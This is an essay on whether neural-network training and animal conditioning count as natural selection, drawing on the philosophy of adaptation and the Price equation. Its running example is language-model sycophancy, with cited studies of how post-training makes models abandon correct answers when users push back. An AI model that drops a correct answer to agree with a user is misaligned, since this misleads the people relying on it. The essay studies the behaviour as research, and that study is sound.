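# Whether gradient descent and reinforcement count as selection, and whether biologists' criteria for adaptation apply to what they produce

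## Adaptation, training and the question that joins them

Evolutionary biologists classify traits by why they exist. An adaptation is a trait that exists, or is common, because natural selection favoured one of its effects. A byproduct exists because it is linked to something else that selection favoured. Psychologists who study animal learning, and more recently researchers who train artificial neural networks, have borrowed this vocabulary because conditioning and training also make some behaviours common and others rare. But biologists developed their tests for populations of reproducing organisms, and it is not obvious that a rat learning a task or a network in training contains anything like such a population.

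A chatbot may correctly answer C when given a multiple-choice question alone, but answer B when the user first says they think the answer is B. Researchers call this tendency to repeat the user's suggested answer sycophancy. Did training favour agreement with the user, or did the agreement come along with something else that training favoured?

The stage of training at which a behaviour appears gives a first clue to its origin. Pretraining on a mass of text produces a base model, and post-training turns it into an assistant, partly by showing it example answers and partly by pushing it towards the kinds of answer that people prefer. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen saved models from five families, from base model to release, and compared the probability each model gave to every option with and without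 a suggestion in the prompt. Every base model already deferred to the suggestion, and a professor's suggestion moved the models more than an unreliable person's did. But when the user objected after the model had answered ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right."), base models largely kept their answers, while every post-trained model gave way more often than its own base. "Sycophancy" therefore covers at least two traits, and a single verdict on it would probably be wrong about one of them.

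Even when a trait appears late in training, its timing does not show whether training favoured the trait itself or produced it as a byproduct. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses one way that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can increase sycophancy. If, among the answers a base model already gives, the agreeing ones tend to earn more reward, then training against that reward makes agreement more frequent. The paper traces the extra reward to a bias in the people who compare answers. On that account, training favoured agreement itself. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that is harder to classify. Sycophantic agreement passed from the models that wrote the preference data to the student model that learned from it, although no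 single example contained explicit sycophancy. That looks more like a byproduct, but one could still argue that training favoured agreement through a signal spread thinly over the whole dataset.

### What the two words mean

In *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, the American biologist George Williams argued that a trait's benefit does not show that it is an adaptation. Investigators should attribute an effect to physical law, or to a lucky side effect of some unrelated adaptation, until there is clear evidence of a mechanism designed to produce it. "Designed" here means shaped by natural selection. By this standard, egg-laying can count as the purpose of a turtle's crawl up the beach, but drowning cannot count as the purpose of a lemming's plunge into the water.

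In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober replaced talk of design with a definition that Lewens (2008), in *Adaptation*, takes as the standard historical one. A trait is an adaptation for a task in a population if and only if it became prevalent there because there was selection for it, and its selective advantage came from helping with the task. The definition doesn't specify how the trait first arose. Lewens imagines a fox born, by extraordinary luck, with working wings. It catches more chickens than other foxes, its cubs inherit the wings, and soon most foxes fly. The wings are adaptations for flying on Sober's definition, though selection did nothing to build the first pair.

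Some biologists find Sober's formula too generous. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, in *Adaptation*, separates an "engineering" sense of the word from a "product of selection" sense. A woodpecker's chisel-tipped beak, thick skull with a spongy lining and very long barbed tongue are adaptations in the engineering sense, because they were built up cumulatively from simpler parts. The peppered moths of industrial England illustrate the product-of-selection sense. Soot blackened the tree trunks, birds ate the white moths that now stood out, and a mostly white population became mostly black without any new mechanism appearing. Lloyd prefers the engineering sense. Sober's formula covers both and leaves open how a trait first arose, so it is the safer starting point for a comparison with training.

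Under Sober's definition, a trait that became common by chance is not an adaptation, even if selection then keeps it common. The human appendix may count as one, although it long ago stopped doing the digestive work that once spread it. To fix this, Lewens looks at recent selection and counts selection that maintains a trait as well as selection that spreads it. This change matters for the chatbot because post-training cannot have introduced the deference that Yao and colleagues found in base models. But if post-training rewards that deference, and it would otherwise have faded, then the deference is there today partly because of its effect.

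A rival definition leaves out history. In 1993, the biologists Kern Reeve and Paul Sherman defined an adaptation as the variant with the highest fitness among a specified set in a given environment. Fitness here means the rate at which a variant persists or multiplies relative to its competitors. An engineer might like this definition, since anyone can measure how much reward a behaviour earns today. But it doesn't address the dispute over the chatbot, which is about the difference between a trait's function and its other effects. Lewens notes that definitions without history have trouble separating the two.

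*Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (Buss, Haselton and colleagues, 1998) defines byproducts as traits that solve no problem of survival or reproduction and need no functional design. They persist because they happen to come with a trait that does solve such a problem. Bones, for example, are white because they contain a lot of calcium, which selection presumably favoured for its strength. Similarly, a reading lamp is designed to give light, and it gives off heat because producing light also produces heat. Buss and colleagues count random noise as a third product of evolution, so a trait that is not an adaptation may be noise rather than a byproduct.

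### The grounds for calling a trait an adaptation

The most direct ground for calling a trait an adaptation is a history in which it spread because of its effect. The record for the moths comes close to showing this. For most traits no such record survives, so biologists compare species instead. Squid, whales and fish are not close relatives, yet all have fins and streamlined bodies, which suggests that life in water favoured both traits. Olson and Arroyo-Santos (2015), in *How to Study Adaptation (and Why to Do It That Way)*, point out that such comparisons assume past populations in which the trait varied, offspring inherited the differences and the differences affected reproduction. No one can observe those populations, but biologists accept that they existed because they would explain the present pattern so well. Comparison can also mislead. Darwin warned against reading the vulture's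 bald head as an adaptation for feeding on carcasses, because the clean-feeding turkey has a bald head too.

A second ground is heritable variation linked to fitness, which biologists can measure in living populations. Olson and Arroyo-Santos describe a study of jewelweed, whose flowers have a nectar spur that ranges from nearly straight to fully curled. The botanists self-fertilised the plants and found that the parents' curvature predicted the offspring's. Hummingbirds stayed longer at flowers with curlier spurs and removed more pollen. In a case like this, biologists can observe nearly everything they would otherwise have to assume: many individuals living at once, offspring that resemble their parents, and reproductive success, which they can at least estimate. They must still assume that the forces at work in one patch of flowers are the ones that shaped living things at large.

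The fit between a trait's structure and its task impressed natural theologians before it impressed biologists, who treat it as evidence of adaptation. Buss and colleagues, following Williams, list its marks as complexity, economy, efficiency, reliability, precision and functionality. Biologists assess fit more precisely with optimality models, which they use to calculate the best available solution and check whether the animal matches it. One such model used a male dung fly's size and the distance to the next cowpat to predict how long he would copulate, and Lloyd reports that experiments confirmed the prediction. Biologists who argue from fit need not observe a population under selection, because they infer one from the premise that only selection could plausibly have produced so good a match.

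That premise causes problems for the argument when it is applied to neural networks. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, found that a small set of attention heads (components that move information from one part of the text to another) carries the user's stated opinion forward. Disabling these heads cut sycophancy substantially and left factual accuracy largely intact. The heads may be specialized for flattery, but they could also belong to a general system for using what the prompt contains. Gradient descent is very good at fitting structure to task whether or not it counts as selection, so the fit shows that something shaped the network, but not that selection did.

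Lastly, we have to rule out that the trait is a byproduct or the result of chance or constraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* entry describes a test by Sober and the biologist Steven Orzack that compares the predictions of a model containing only natural selection with those of a model that adds other influences, such as genetic drift (random change that arises because populations are finite) or genetic and developmental limits. The test assumes a population of some definite size and a system of heredity that can tie traits together. A weak adaptive explanation is not enough to show that a trait is a byproduct. Lewens gives the example of a duck-billed dinosaur's hollow crest, for which palaeontologists have proposed uses ranging from a weapon to an air tank. The claim that the crest is a side effect of something else is also a hypothesis that needs evidence.

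Lloyd gives a form with blanks that a selection explanation must fill in: a population, variation in the trait, a genetic or cellular basis, a mechanism that connects the trait to fitness, and an environmental pressure. For guppies, the blanks are easy to fill in, at least in principle.

### Gradient descent, reinforcement learning and conditioning

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers, its parameters. Gradient descent changes these numbers step by step in the direction that most reduces a measured error. A single parameter is enough to show how. Call it *a*, and let the error be (*a* − 1)², which is zero when *a* equals 1. Start at *a* = 0, where the error is 1. The slope of the error is 2(*a* − 1), which at this point comes to −2, so increasing *a* will lower the error. The rule is to subtract the slope times a small number, the learning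 rate. With a rate of 0.1, the update is

*a* (new) = 0 − 0.1 × (−2) = 0.2

and the error falls from 1 to 0.64. The next update would take *a* to 0.36, and each one after that covers a fifth of the distance still left. At no point did two values of *a* exist side by side and compete. The formula supplied 0.2 directly.

Pretraining does the same with billions of parameters and a great deal of text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of one). The less probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the larger the error, and gradient descent adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The error depends only on how well the model predicts text, not on whether it agrees with users. But people who write down a claim often build on it, and they defer to experts when they do, so a model that predicts human writing well may also learn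 deference. That would be a natural explanation for what Yao and colleagues saw in base models, though their measurements do not establish it.

Reinforcement learning scores each of the model's answers instead of giving it correct text to imitate. It adjusts the policy, which is the probability of each possible output in each situation. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes the steps of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method for language models. The model produces a group of answers to the same question, and a reward function scores each one, for instance 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's scores spread.

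Suppose the model gives eight answers and three are correct. The average is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each correct answer has an advantage of roughly 1.29 and each wrong one roughly −0.77. A gradient step then changes the parameters to make answers with positive advantage more probable and those with negative advantage less probable. This is called a policy gradient update. If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Because each answer is scored as a whole, other features that the better answers share can also become more common. This is how a small model that Soubki and colleagues rewarded only for correct arithmetic came to follow hints more often.

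Operant conditioning is a change in how often an animal does something as a result of what followed when it did so before. In the usual demonstration, an experimenter puts a hungry rat in a box with a lever. The rat sniffs, rears, scratches at the walls and eventually leans on the lever, and a food pellet drops into a tray. Over the following minutes or sessions, the rat presses the lever more often and spends less time on its other behaviors. If the experimenter stops the food, pressing gradually declines. The chatbot's puzzle can also arise here. A rat that happened to use its left paw when the first pellets fell may keep using it, although either paw works equally well.

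If an engineer knew that training had rewarded agreement itself, they would look for the fault in whatever scored the answers, and could hope to fix it there. But if agreement came along with something the engineer wants to keep, such as close attention to what the user writes, there may be nothing in the scoring that rewards agreement itself, and the engineer would have to separate the two.

Biologists' criteria might tell these cases apart, but they depend on assumptions about variation, inheritance and fitness. The question is therefore how far gradient descent, reinforcement learning and operant conditioning meet those assumptions, and which criteria can still distinguish an adaptation from a byproduct when a process does not meet them.

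## What makes a process selection

In the worked example of gradient descent, a single number changed step by step, with no alternatives competing against it. Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, call this kind of change transformational, meaning that a system changes because each of its members goes through the same change. In one of their examples, the whole collection of stars evolves because every star swells into a red giant, shrinks to a white dwarf and burns out. The naturalist Lamarck explained the giraffe's neck similarly, supposing that each giraffe stretched for the treetops and passed its longer neck on. Darwin's theory, by contrast, is variational. Giraffes differ in neck length to begin with, some types persist while others disappear, and the average neck gets longer although no giraffe has stretched.

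Training a neural network only partly fits Levins and Lewontin's description of transformational change. It fits in that there is a single network, which itself changes. But they describe transformational change as an unfolding from within, through stages in a fixed order, with the outside world doing little more than starting or blocking the process. The outside world contributes much more to training, since the same untrained network can become a translator or a chess player depending on the data.

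Whether a process is selection also depends on what we count as a member of the population. A flask of bacteria can become resistant to a drug without any cell in it changing, because resistant cells replace the others. Similarly, a network that only ever changes as a whole might contain a population of smaller things, such as the different answers it can give to one question. Once we have named the things that vary, the answer still depends on the definition of selection, and biologists and philosophers have several.

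### Bacteria, antibodies and stones

A good definition should include two biological processes and exclude a third, lifeless one.

In a hypothetical population of a million bacteria, 100 carry a mutation that protects them from an antibiotic. A dose kills 99.9% of the unprotected cells and none of the protected ones. About 1,000 unprotected cells survive alongside the 100, so the resistant share rises from 0.01% to 9%. The survivors divide until there are a million cells again, and daughter cells inherit the mutation if their mothers had it. A second dose leaves about 91,000 resistant cells and 900 others, making the population 99% resistant.

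The immune response is a less obvious case of selection. According to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, early theories held that the body takes an impression of an invader, as wax takes the form of a stamp. That would be instruction, in which the surroundings supply the correct form instead of selecting among existing ones. In 1955 the immunologist Niels Jerne proposed that the body already makes antibodies of a great many shapes, and that the invader only selects the ones that fit. According to Darden and Cain's *Selection Type Theories* (1989), Jerne thought that an antibody bound to an invader could enter a cell and prompt it to make more of the same molecule. Macfarlane Burnet found this unlikely, because nobody knew of a cell that copied a protein it had taken in, and he proposed that selection acts on cells instead of molecules.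 In his theory, each cell makes one type of antibody and carries a matching receptor on its surface. When a receptor binds to the invader, the cell divides to form a clone, whose cells release the antibody. Later work has complicated Burnet's theory, but its basic idea has held up.

The lifeless process is the sorting of stones by waves on a beach. The waves drag the small stones away and leave the large ones, so the average size of the remaining stones increases. Differences in size determine which stones stay, but the stones don't reproduce.

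### Selection without reproduction

The loosest usage comes from biologists who measure selection in living populations. Svensson (2023) quotes the geneticists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold, who wrote in 1983 that selection acts on traits within a generation, whatever their genetic basis. Whether the next generation changes in response is a separate question that depends on heredity. On this usage, the first dose of antibiotic is a complete episode of selection before any survivor has divided. The stones come close to qualifying too, because they differ in size and size affects which ones remain. Perhaps they are excluded only because Lande and Arnold were writing about organisms.

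Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, considers a case much like that first dose, in which one type of individual dies of disease faster than another and nobody reproduces. He treats such culling as part of evolution by natural selection but not enough for it. He also thinks it is pointless to look for the smallest fragment of the process that deserves the name. Some of the disagreement is therefore verbal, since Lande and Arnold are defining selection and he is defining the evolution it can bring about.

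Darden and Cain also leave reproduction optional, but they are stricter about causes. They wanted a scheme that would cover any theory of how one thing comes to fit another by selection. According to the scheme, a selection process typically occurs if:

1. a set of things, the Ys, exists;
2. the Ys differ in whether they have some property P;
3. they are in an environment E that contains a critical factor F;
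4. because they differ in P, they interact differently with E;
5. F affects the interaction, so that
6. having P causes the Ys that have it to benefit, and the others suffer;
7. the Ys with P, or something associated with them, may then reproduce more;
8. longer-range benefits may follow.

For the bacteria, P is the protective mutation and F is the drug. For the immune response, P is a receptor of a certain shape and F is some feature of the invader that the receptor fits. The critical factor is needed because a difference in behaviour may not affect success. Toads with longer tongues can catch insects from further away, but if insects are plentiful, every toad eats its fill and a longer tongue gives no advantage.

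The scheme also excludes changes that are due to luck. Darden and Cain borrow a distinction from the palaeontologists Elisabeth Vrba and Stephen Jay Gould, who use "sorting" for any difference in birth and death rates, whatever its cause, and "selection" for one possible cause. If a technician starts a new culture from a single drop, and the drop happens to hold mostly resistant cells, the resistant type becomes common through sorting without selection.

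Darden and Cain suggest that theories without the seventh step might be called theories of "election" instead. One reason to still count them as selection theories is the neurobiologist Gerald Edelman's theory of the brain. Edelman supposed that many groups of neurons, each with different internal wiring, can respond to the same signal, and that the brain reinforces the groups that respond well. No group makes copies of itself. When Darden and Cain applied their scheme to this theory, they found that Edelman had not said which property of the wiring makes one group respond better than another. Anyone who describes the training of a network as selection would have to answer the same question. Besides showing that some outputs become more probable, they would have to name the property that made the difference and the feature of the reward or the data that made it matter.

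The stones easily satisfy the first five steps. Whether they satisfy the sixth depends on the word "benefit", which Darden and Cain admit is vague and needs a value judgment. They allow any immediate effect on the Ys to count, so staying on the beach could presumably be a benefit to a stone. If so, the waves select the large stones. That seems too generous, though some philosophers think persistence alone can be enough for selection.

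### Lewontin's three conditions

The most commonly cited conditions do require reproduction. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Different types have different rates of survival and reproduction in different environments.
3. The contributions of parents and of their offspring to future generations are correlated, which is to say that fitness is heritable.

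Lewontin wrote that the population will evolve as long as these principles hold. The principles do not require genes, so any mechanism that makes offspring resemble their parents will do. They also do not require a struggle over scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster will make up a growing share of the population without taking anything from the other.

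Lewontin applied the principles to RNA molecules, which are much simpler than bacteria. In experiments by Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues, these molecules copied themselves in a test tube with the help of an enzyme, and occasional errors produced mutants. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. At the rates with the chemical, and with enough raw material, a mutant that began as one molecule in a thousand would be in the majority after 41 minutes. Lewontin also presented Burnet's theory as a model of selection among cells. It is therefore odd that the 1983 essay describes the evolution of living organisms as the only historical process known to be variational.

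The stones do not meet this condition, because a stone has neither parents nor offspring. Lewontin made a similar point about the first organic molecules on Earth. According to the view he reported, none of them could yet serve as a template for its own production, so they had no heredity and natural selection was impossible.

Godfrey-Smith found several faults in the wording. The third principle wrongly requires fitness itself to be heritable. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects reproduction, so only height has to be heritable. Lewontin's later versions corrected this, but they also replaced "rates" with numbers of offspring, which doesn't work for the bacteria in broth. Every cell divides into two, but if one type divides daily and the other every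 two days, a cell of the faster type has 1,024 descendants after ten days and a cell of the slower type has 32. Counting offspring per individual would miss this difference, even though it is plainly evolution by natural selection.

The conditions also don't guarantee change. Suppose a population has two large and two small individuals that reproduce asexually. One large individual has two large offspring and the other has one small one. One small individual has one small offspring and the other has none. Large individuals have reproduced more, and offspring tend to resemble their parents, but the new generation still has two large and two small members. The large individuals' reproductive advantage was exactly offset because one of them had a small offspring. A formula based on the covariance between trait and fitness can separate the effects of reproduction and inheritance. Similarly, a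 behaviour in training might be under selection even if it stays equally common from one checkpoint to the next.

In the 1983 essay, Darwinian variation arises independently of what the organism needs. Godfrey-Smith does not require this. He thinks Darwinian evolution can work on variation that is already biased in a useful direction, though selection may then explain less of the result. On his view, gradient descent could still count as selection even though it computes a helpful direction before it moves, but it is unclear how much selection would explain.

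### Replicators, interactors and repeated cycles

Lewontin's conditions apply to a single set of things that vary, reproduce and inherit. The philosopher David Hull distinguished two roles, the replicator and the interactor. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains, he started from Richard Dawkins's replicators, of which genes are the standard example. Replicators make copies of themselves and affect their own survival through the bodies they help to build. In 1980 Hull introduced the word "interactor" for anything that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole in a way that causes some replicators to be copied more than others. Selection is then a process in which some interactors do better than others and so cause this difference in copying.

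In the flask, the resistance gene is a replicator and the cell around it is an interactor. In the immune response, the genes for an antibody are replicators and the cell that carries them is an interactor. A stone meets the waves as a cohesive whole, but nothing gets copied as a result, so it isn't an interactor in Hull's sense.

Godfrey-Smith writes in his textbook chapter that he once found this distinction helpful and now thinks it is a mistake. He objects that selection doesn't need faithful copies. It is enough, given the other conditions, that parents and offspring are more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. Sexual organisms do not copy themselves, yet populations of them evolve by natural selection, and Lewontin's conditions describe this without a second role. Hull's framework still has defenders. Papale and Doolittle (2024), in *Towards a More General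 Theory of Evolution by Natural Selection*, build on it to extend Darwinian explanations further. But if Godfrey-Smith is right, we would need to find things in a network that produce others and resemble them more closely than chance, though the copies needn't be exact.

*A general account of selection* (Hull, Langman and Glenn 2001) gives the strictest of the definitions that give a yes or no answer. It requires replication, variation and environmental interaction. Replication has to alternate with environmental interaction, so that changes that arise in copying are passed on at different rates because of how their bearers fared. *Multiply concurrent replication* (Hull and Glenn 2005) explicitly refers to repeated cycles. A single dose of antibiotic would not meet this definition, but repeated rounds of dosing and regrowth would, provided that the bacteria also mutate along the way.

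Godfrey-Smith's chapter gives a reason to require repetition, although he does not make it a condition. The ancient philosophers Empedocles and Lucretius imagined an early period when all sorts of creatures appeared and the monsters died out. That is variation followed by culling, but it happens once, so it can explain only why some of the original creatures remain. An eye needs many genetic changes. If selection spreads a combination that has all but one of them, there are far more individuals in which the last mutation could occur. Selection can help to produce new structures in this way only if another round of variation starts from its results.

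The immune response meets the 2001 definition surprisingly well. *Inference of germinal center evolutionary dynamics via simulation-based deep learning* describes how antibody-producing cells, or B cells, alternate between two zones of small structures called germinal centres. They divide and mutate in the dark zone, and in the light zone those that bind the invader more tightly tend to outcompete the rest. Average binding strength rises over several weeks and many generations of cells. Hull, Langman and Glenn point out that the organism's role is unusual, because it contains the process but its offspring do not inherit the result.

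They also regard selection as extremely wasteful, and think it can produce complexity and novelty mainly because it wastes so much. Gradient descent has no rivals to discard, so it looks much less wasteful, which gives some reason to doubt that it is selection. The 2001 definition was meant to cover operant learning, but Hull and Glenn concede that operant learning poses more serious problems than genes or antibodies do.

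The stones fail again, and not for want of repetition. The waves come back every few seconds, but no copying happens in between.

### Selection as a matter of degree

Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, gave up on a single line between selection and everything else. A Darwinian population, in his minimal sense, is a collection of things that vary, reproduce at different rates and pass on their differences to some extent. Some of these populations are clear examples of Darwinian evolution and others are marginal, and he uses several parameters to tell how clear a case is:

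- H, the fidelity of heredity, is how reliably offspring resemble their parents.
- V is the amount of variation in the population.
- C, continuity, is the smoothness of the fitness landscape. It is high when a small change in a trait makes only a small change in fitness.
- α is the degree to which individuals compete, so that one's success in reproducing comes at another's expense.
- S is how far differences in reproduction depend on what the individuals are like in themselves. Limb length counts towards it and being struck by lightning does not.

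He says the list is incomplete. The clearest cases have high values of H, C and S, and these are the populations in which selection can build complex adaptations step by step.

The bacteria do well on most of these. Daughter cells are close copies of their mothers, although bacteria can also pick up resistance genes from unrelated neighbours, which makes it less clear which cell is the parent. Under the drug, S is high because a cell's survival depends largely on the mutation. C depends on the route to resistance. It is low if one mutation saves a cell that would otherwise certainly die, and higher if several mutations each add a little protection. Competition can be absent, as in Lewontin's broth. Lewontin did not think it essential, whereas Matthewson, in *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations*, argues that competition over reproduction is a core attribute of the clearest cases. The two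 positions are compatible, since Lewontin was stating the minimum for selection.

There is now enough evidence to score B cells roughly. DeWitt, Vora and colleagues (2025), in *Replaying germinal center evolution on a quantified affinity landscape*, set off more than a hundred germinal centre reactions from the same starting cell type and estimated how tightly each resulting cell bound its target. The outcomes were predictable, and selection was persistent but noisy. The noise suggests a middling S, since binding strength affects a cell's success but doesn't fully determine it. Mutation biases also limited which variants could arise, which restricts V. The immune response is therefore selection on every definition here, but not quite the textbook case that Burnet's theory suggests.

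The stones are not even a marginal Darwinian population, because they have no parents and so H has no value for them. They might still appear to score well on V and S, since they vary and whether they stay depends on their own size.

In the later textbook chapter, Godfrey-Smith also distinguishes two ways that successful variants can become more common. They may reproduce, as bacteria do, or a central mechanism may retain them. He puts trial-and-error learning in the second group, because the brain registers a behaviour's good result and produces something similar next time, without the behaviour itself reproducing. A policy gradient update seems to belong there too, since the algorithm retains correct answers and the answers have no offspring.

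Such a process may support some of the biologists' criteria without being a Darwinian population, because the criteria do not all depend on the same parameters. The jewelweed study depended on offspring resembling their parents and on a link between spur shape and the plant's success. It would have worked just as well if the plants had hardly competed.

The bacteria and the B cells satisfy every account in the table.

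| Account | Must the members reproduce? | What else it demands | Do the stones pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lande and Arnold, quoted by Svensson | No | Selection acts on traits within a generation | Only if it applies beyond organisms |
| Darden and Cain | No, but without it the process is "election" | A critical factor makes the varying property a cause of benefit | Probably, as election |
| Lewontin | Yes | Variation, different rates of survival and reproduction, heritable fitness | No |
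| Hull's replicators and interactors | Yes, by copying | The differing success of interactors causes differential copying | No |
| Hull, Langman and Glenn | Yes, by copying | Variation, and copying that alternates with environmental interaction over repeated cycles | No |
| Godfrey-Smith | Yes | Variation, some inheritance and differences in reproduction; clear cases also have high H, C and S | No |

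## The Price equation and how little it requires

In the population of two large and two small individuals, the large ones reproduced more, yet the average size stayed the same. An equation that George Price published in 1970 accounts for this by splitting any change in the average value of a trait in a population into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. Because the equation applies so widely, it is a natural starting point for treating evolution and learning as one kind of process.

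### The derivation

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives the equation from a list of "parents" and a list of "offspring", with each offspring matched to one parent. A parent has a trait value *z* and makes up a share *q* of the first list. Its offspring have an average trait value *z′* and make up a share *q′* of the second. Fitness *w* is *q′*/*q*, the factor by which a parent's share grows or shrinks, and Δ*z* is *z′* − *z*, the difference between the offspring's average trait value and their parent's.

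If Σ stands for the sum over all parents, the change in the average is

Δ*z̄* = Σ*q′z′* − Σ*qz*

Replacing *q′* with *qw*, and *z′* with *z* + Δ*z*, gives

Δ*z̄* = (Σ*qwz* − Σ*qz*) + Σ*qw*Δ*z*

Since the new shares add up to 1, the average of *w* is 1. The bracket is therefore the covariance of *w* and *z*, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. With E for the average over parents, this is the Price equation:

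Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

The covariance, or selection term, is positive when parents with higher trait values tend to have higher fitness. The other part is the transmission term, which is positive when offspring have higher trait values than their parents on average, with fitter parents counting for more in the average.

Suppose three parents with trait values 1, 2 and 3 leave 1, 2 and 3 offspring respectively, each identical to its parent. The parents' average is 2. The six offspring have values 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3, which average 2.33. Each parent was a third of the original population, and their offspring make up a sixth, a third and a half of the new one, so the fitnesses are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The average of *wz* is (0.5 + 2 + 4.5)/3 = 2.33. Subtracting the average fitness times the average trait value, 1 × 2, leaves a selection term of 0.33. The transmission term is zero because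 the offspring match their parents. If every offspring's value were instead 0.5 below its parent's, the selection term would still be 0.33, but the transmission term would be −0.5 and the offspring would average 1.83.

The example of two large and two small individuals works the same way. If large is scored as 1 and small as 0, the selection term is +0.25, and the large parent with a small offspring contributes a transmission term of −0.25, so the two terms cancel.

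### What the derivation leaves out

The derivation needs only a set of things before, a set of things after, a correspondence between them and a weight for each. It doesn't require a parent to produce its offspring. Price meant the equation to be this general. *The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) repeats his examples of a shopper who picks the good apples from a grocer's stock and a chemist who mixes a solution by pouring more from the stronger flasks. In the shopper's case, each apple counts as its own offspring. Suppose there are three apples of quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the shopper takes the best. Average quality rises from 0.5 in the shop to 0.9 in the basket, so the selection term is 0.4. If the shopper's handling also bruises the apples, lowering the quality of each by 0.05, the transmission term is −0.05.

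By this standard, the stones on the beach also undergo selection, because the proportion of large ones increases. Lamarck's stretching giraffes don't undergo selection if each leaves one calf with a slightly longer neck than its own, because their fitnesses are all equal and the transmission term accounts for the whole change.

A network in training is like the giraffes if we count it as the only member of its population. Its share is 1 before and after the update, so nothing can covary with fitness, and the move of the parameter *a* from 0 to 0.2 is all transmission. But we can also treat the possible answers to a question as the members and their probabilities as the shares. If an update raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.375 to 0.45, the answers stay the same and only their shares change, so the whole rise of 0.075 is selection. The same gradient step can be entirely transmission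 or entirely selection, depending on what we count as the population. Soubki and colleagues use the equation to account for changes in language models, and any such account depends on this choice.

### Frank's law

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses the equation to write natural selection and most learning algorithms in one form:

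Δ*θ* = *Mf* + *b* + *ξ*

Here *θ* is a list of parameters, which a biologist would call traits. For a population it holds their averages.

The force *f* is the slope of performance against each parameter. In the three-parent example, *f* is 0.5 because fitness rises by 0.5 for each unit of the trait. The metric *M* determines how far a given force moves the parameters. In a population, *M* is the variance of the trait, here 2/3, so the product *Mf* is 0.33, which equals the selection term. This holds even if the points don't lie on a straight line, because the slope of the best-fitting line times the variance always equals the covariance. With several traits, *M* also contains their covariances, so a force on one trait can move another.

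The bias *b* comes from the transmission term and covers changes in the parameters themselves that the current force does not produce. In machine learning it includes momentum, the tendency of an update to continue in the direction of earlier ones. Frank adds the noise *ξ*, which averages zero, at the end to complete the law.

To get from populations to a single network, Frank lets the population shrink towards a point. The slope of the best-fitting line then becomes the ordinary gradient. But the variance goes to zero, which would make the selection term zero too, so Frank replaces the covariances with some other metric. He justifies this by arguing that the update depends only on quantities such as *M*, *f* and *b*, wherever they come from. Once we know them, we don't need the shares in the population to predict where the parameters will move.

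In plain gradient descent, *M* is the learning rate, which is the same in every direction, and the bias and noise terms are zero. Frank's law uses performance, which is the error with its sign reversed. In the earlier example, the slope of performance at *a* = 0 is 2 and the learning rate is 0.1, so *Mf* is 0.2, as before. The other algorithms give the terms different values.

| Process | Force | Metric | Bias | Noise |
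|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Slope of fitness against the traits | Variances and covariances of the traits | Changes in transmission | Chance |
| Bayesian updating | Slope of relative likelihood against the parameters | Variances and covariances under the prior beliefs | None | None |
| Gradient descent | Gradient of performance | Learning rate | None | None |
| Stochastic gradient descent | Gradient of performance | Learning rate | None | Error from using a small random sample of the data |
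| Adam, a widely used optimiser | Gradient of performance | Learning rate, reduced where recent gradients were large or erratic | Momentum | Sampling error, as above |

Bayesian updating, the revision of beliefs in light of evidence, fits the Price equation without any shrinking. Suppose two hypotheses each have a probability of 1/2, and the evidence is twice as likely under the first. Dividing each likelihood by the average likelihood gives the hypotheses' fitnesses, 4/3 and 2/3. Multiplying these by the original probabilities gives new probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The hypotheses gain or lose share without having offspring.

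Replacing the metric hides a large difference between a population and a network. If all three parents had the trait value 2, *M* would be zero, and no force, however strong, could move the average. A population can move only in directions in which its members already vary, whereas a single network can move in any direction in which performance has a slope, because an engineer chooses *M*. Frank points out this difference. Gradient descent can therefore satisfy the law without the variation that nearly every definition of selection requires.

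### Whether fitting the equation makes a process selection

Any change in an average fits the Price equation, including changes that nobody would call selection. Gradient descent therefore doesn't count as selection merely because it fits Frank's law, which comes from that equation. In *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026), Frank shows that the equation's algebra is just the product rule for differences, which economists use to analyse wage gaps and demographers use to compare death rates. Suppose that 1% of the young and 5% of the old die each year in each of two towns. If half of the first town is old and 70% of the second is, their death rates are 3% and 3.8%. With the towns as the two lists and age groups as the members, the whole difference of 0.8 points falls in the selection term, even though the second town may have more old people simply because it has a nursing home.

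Critics conclude that the equation is empty. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer's joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than the other side. *The problem with the price equation* (2020) argues that the equation's generality makes its terms lose their meaning except in certain simple models. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* argues similarly that several rules for the evolution of social behaviour can be fully general and always get the direction of selection right, so we also need to ask whether their terms mean anything.

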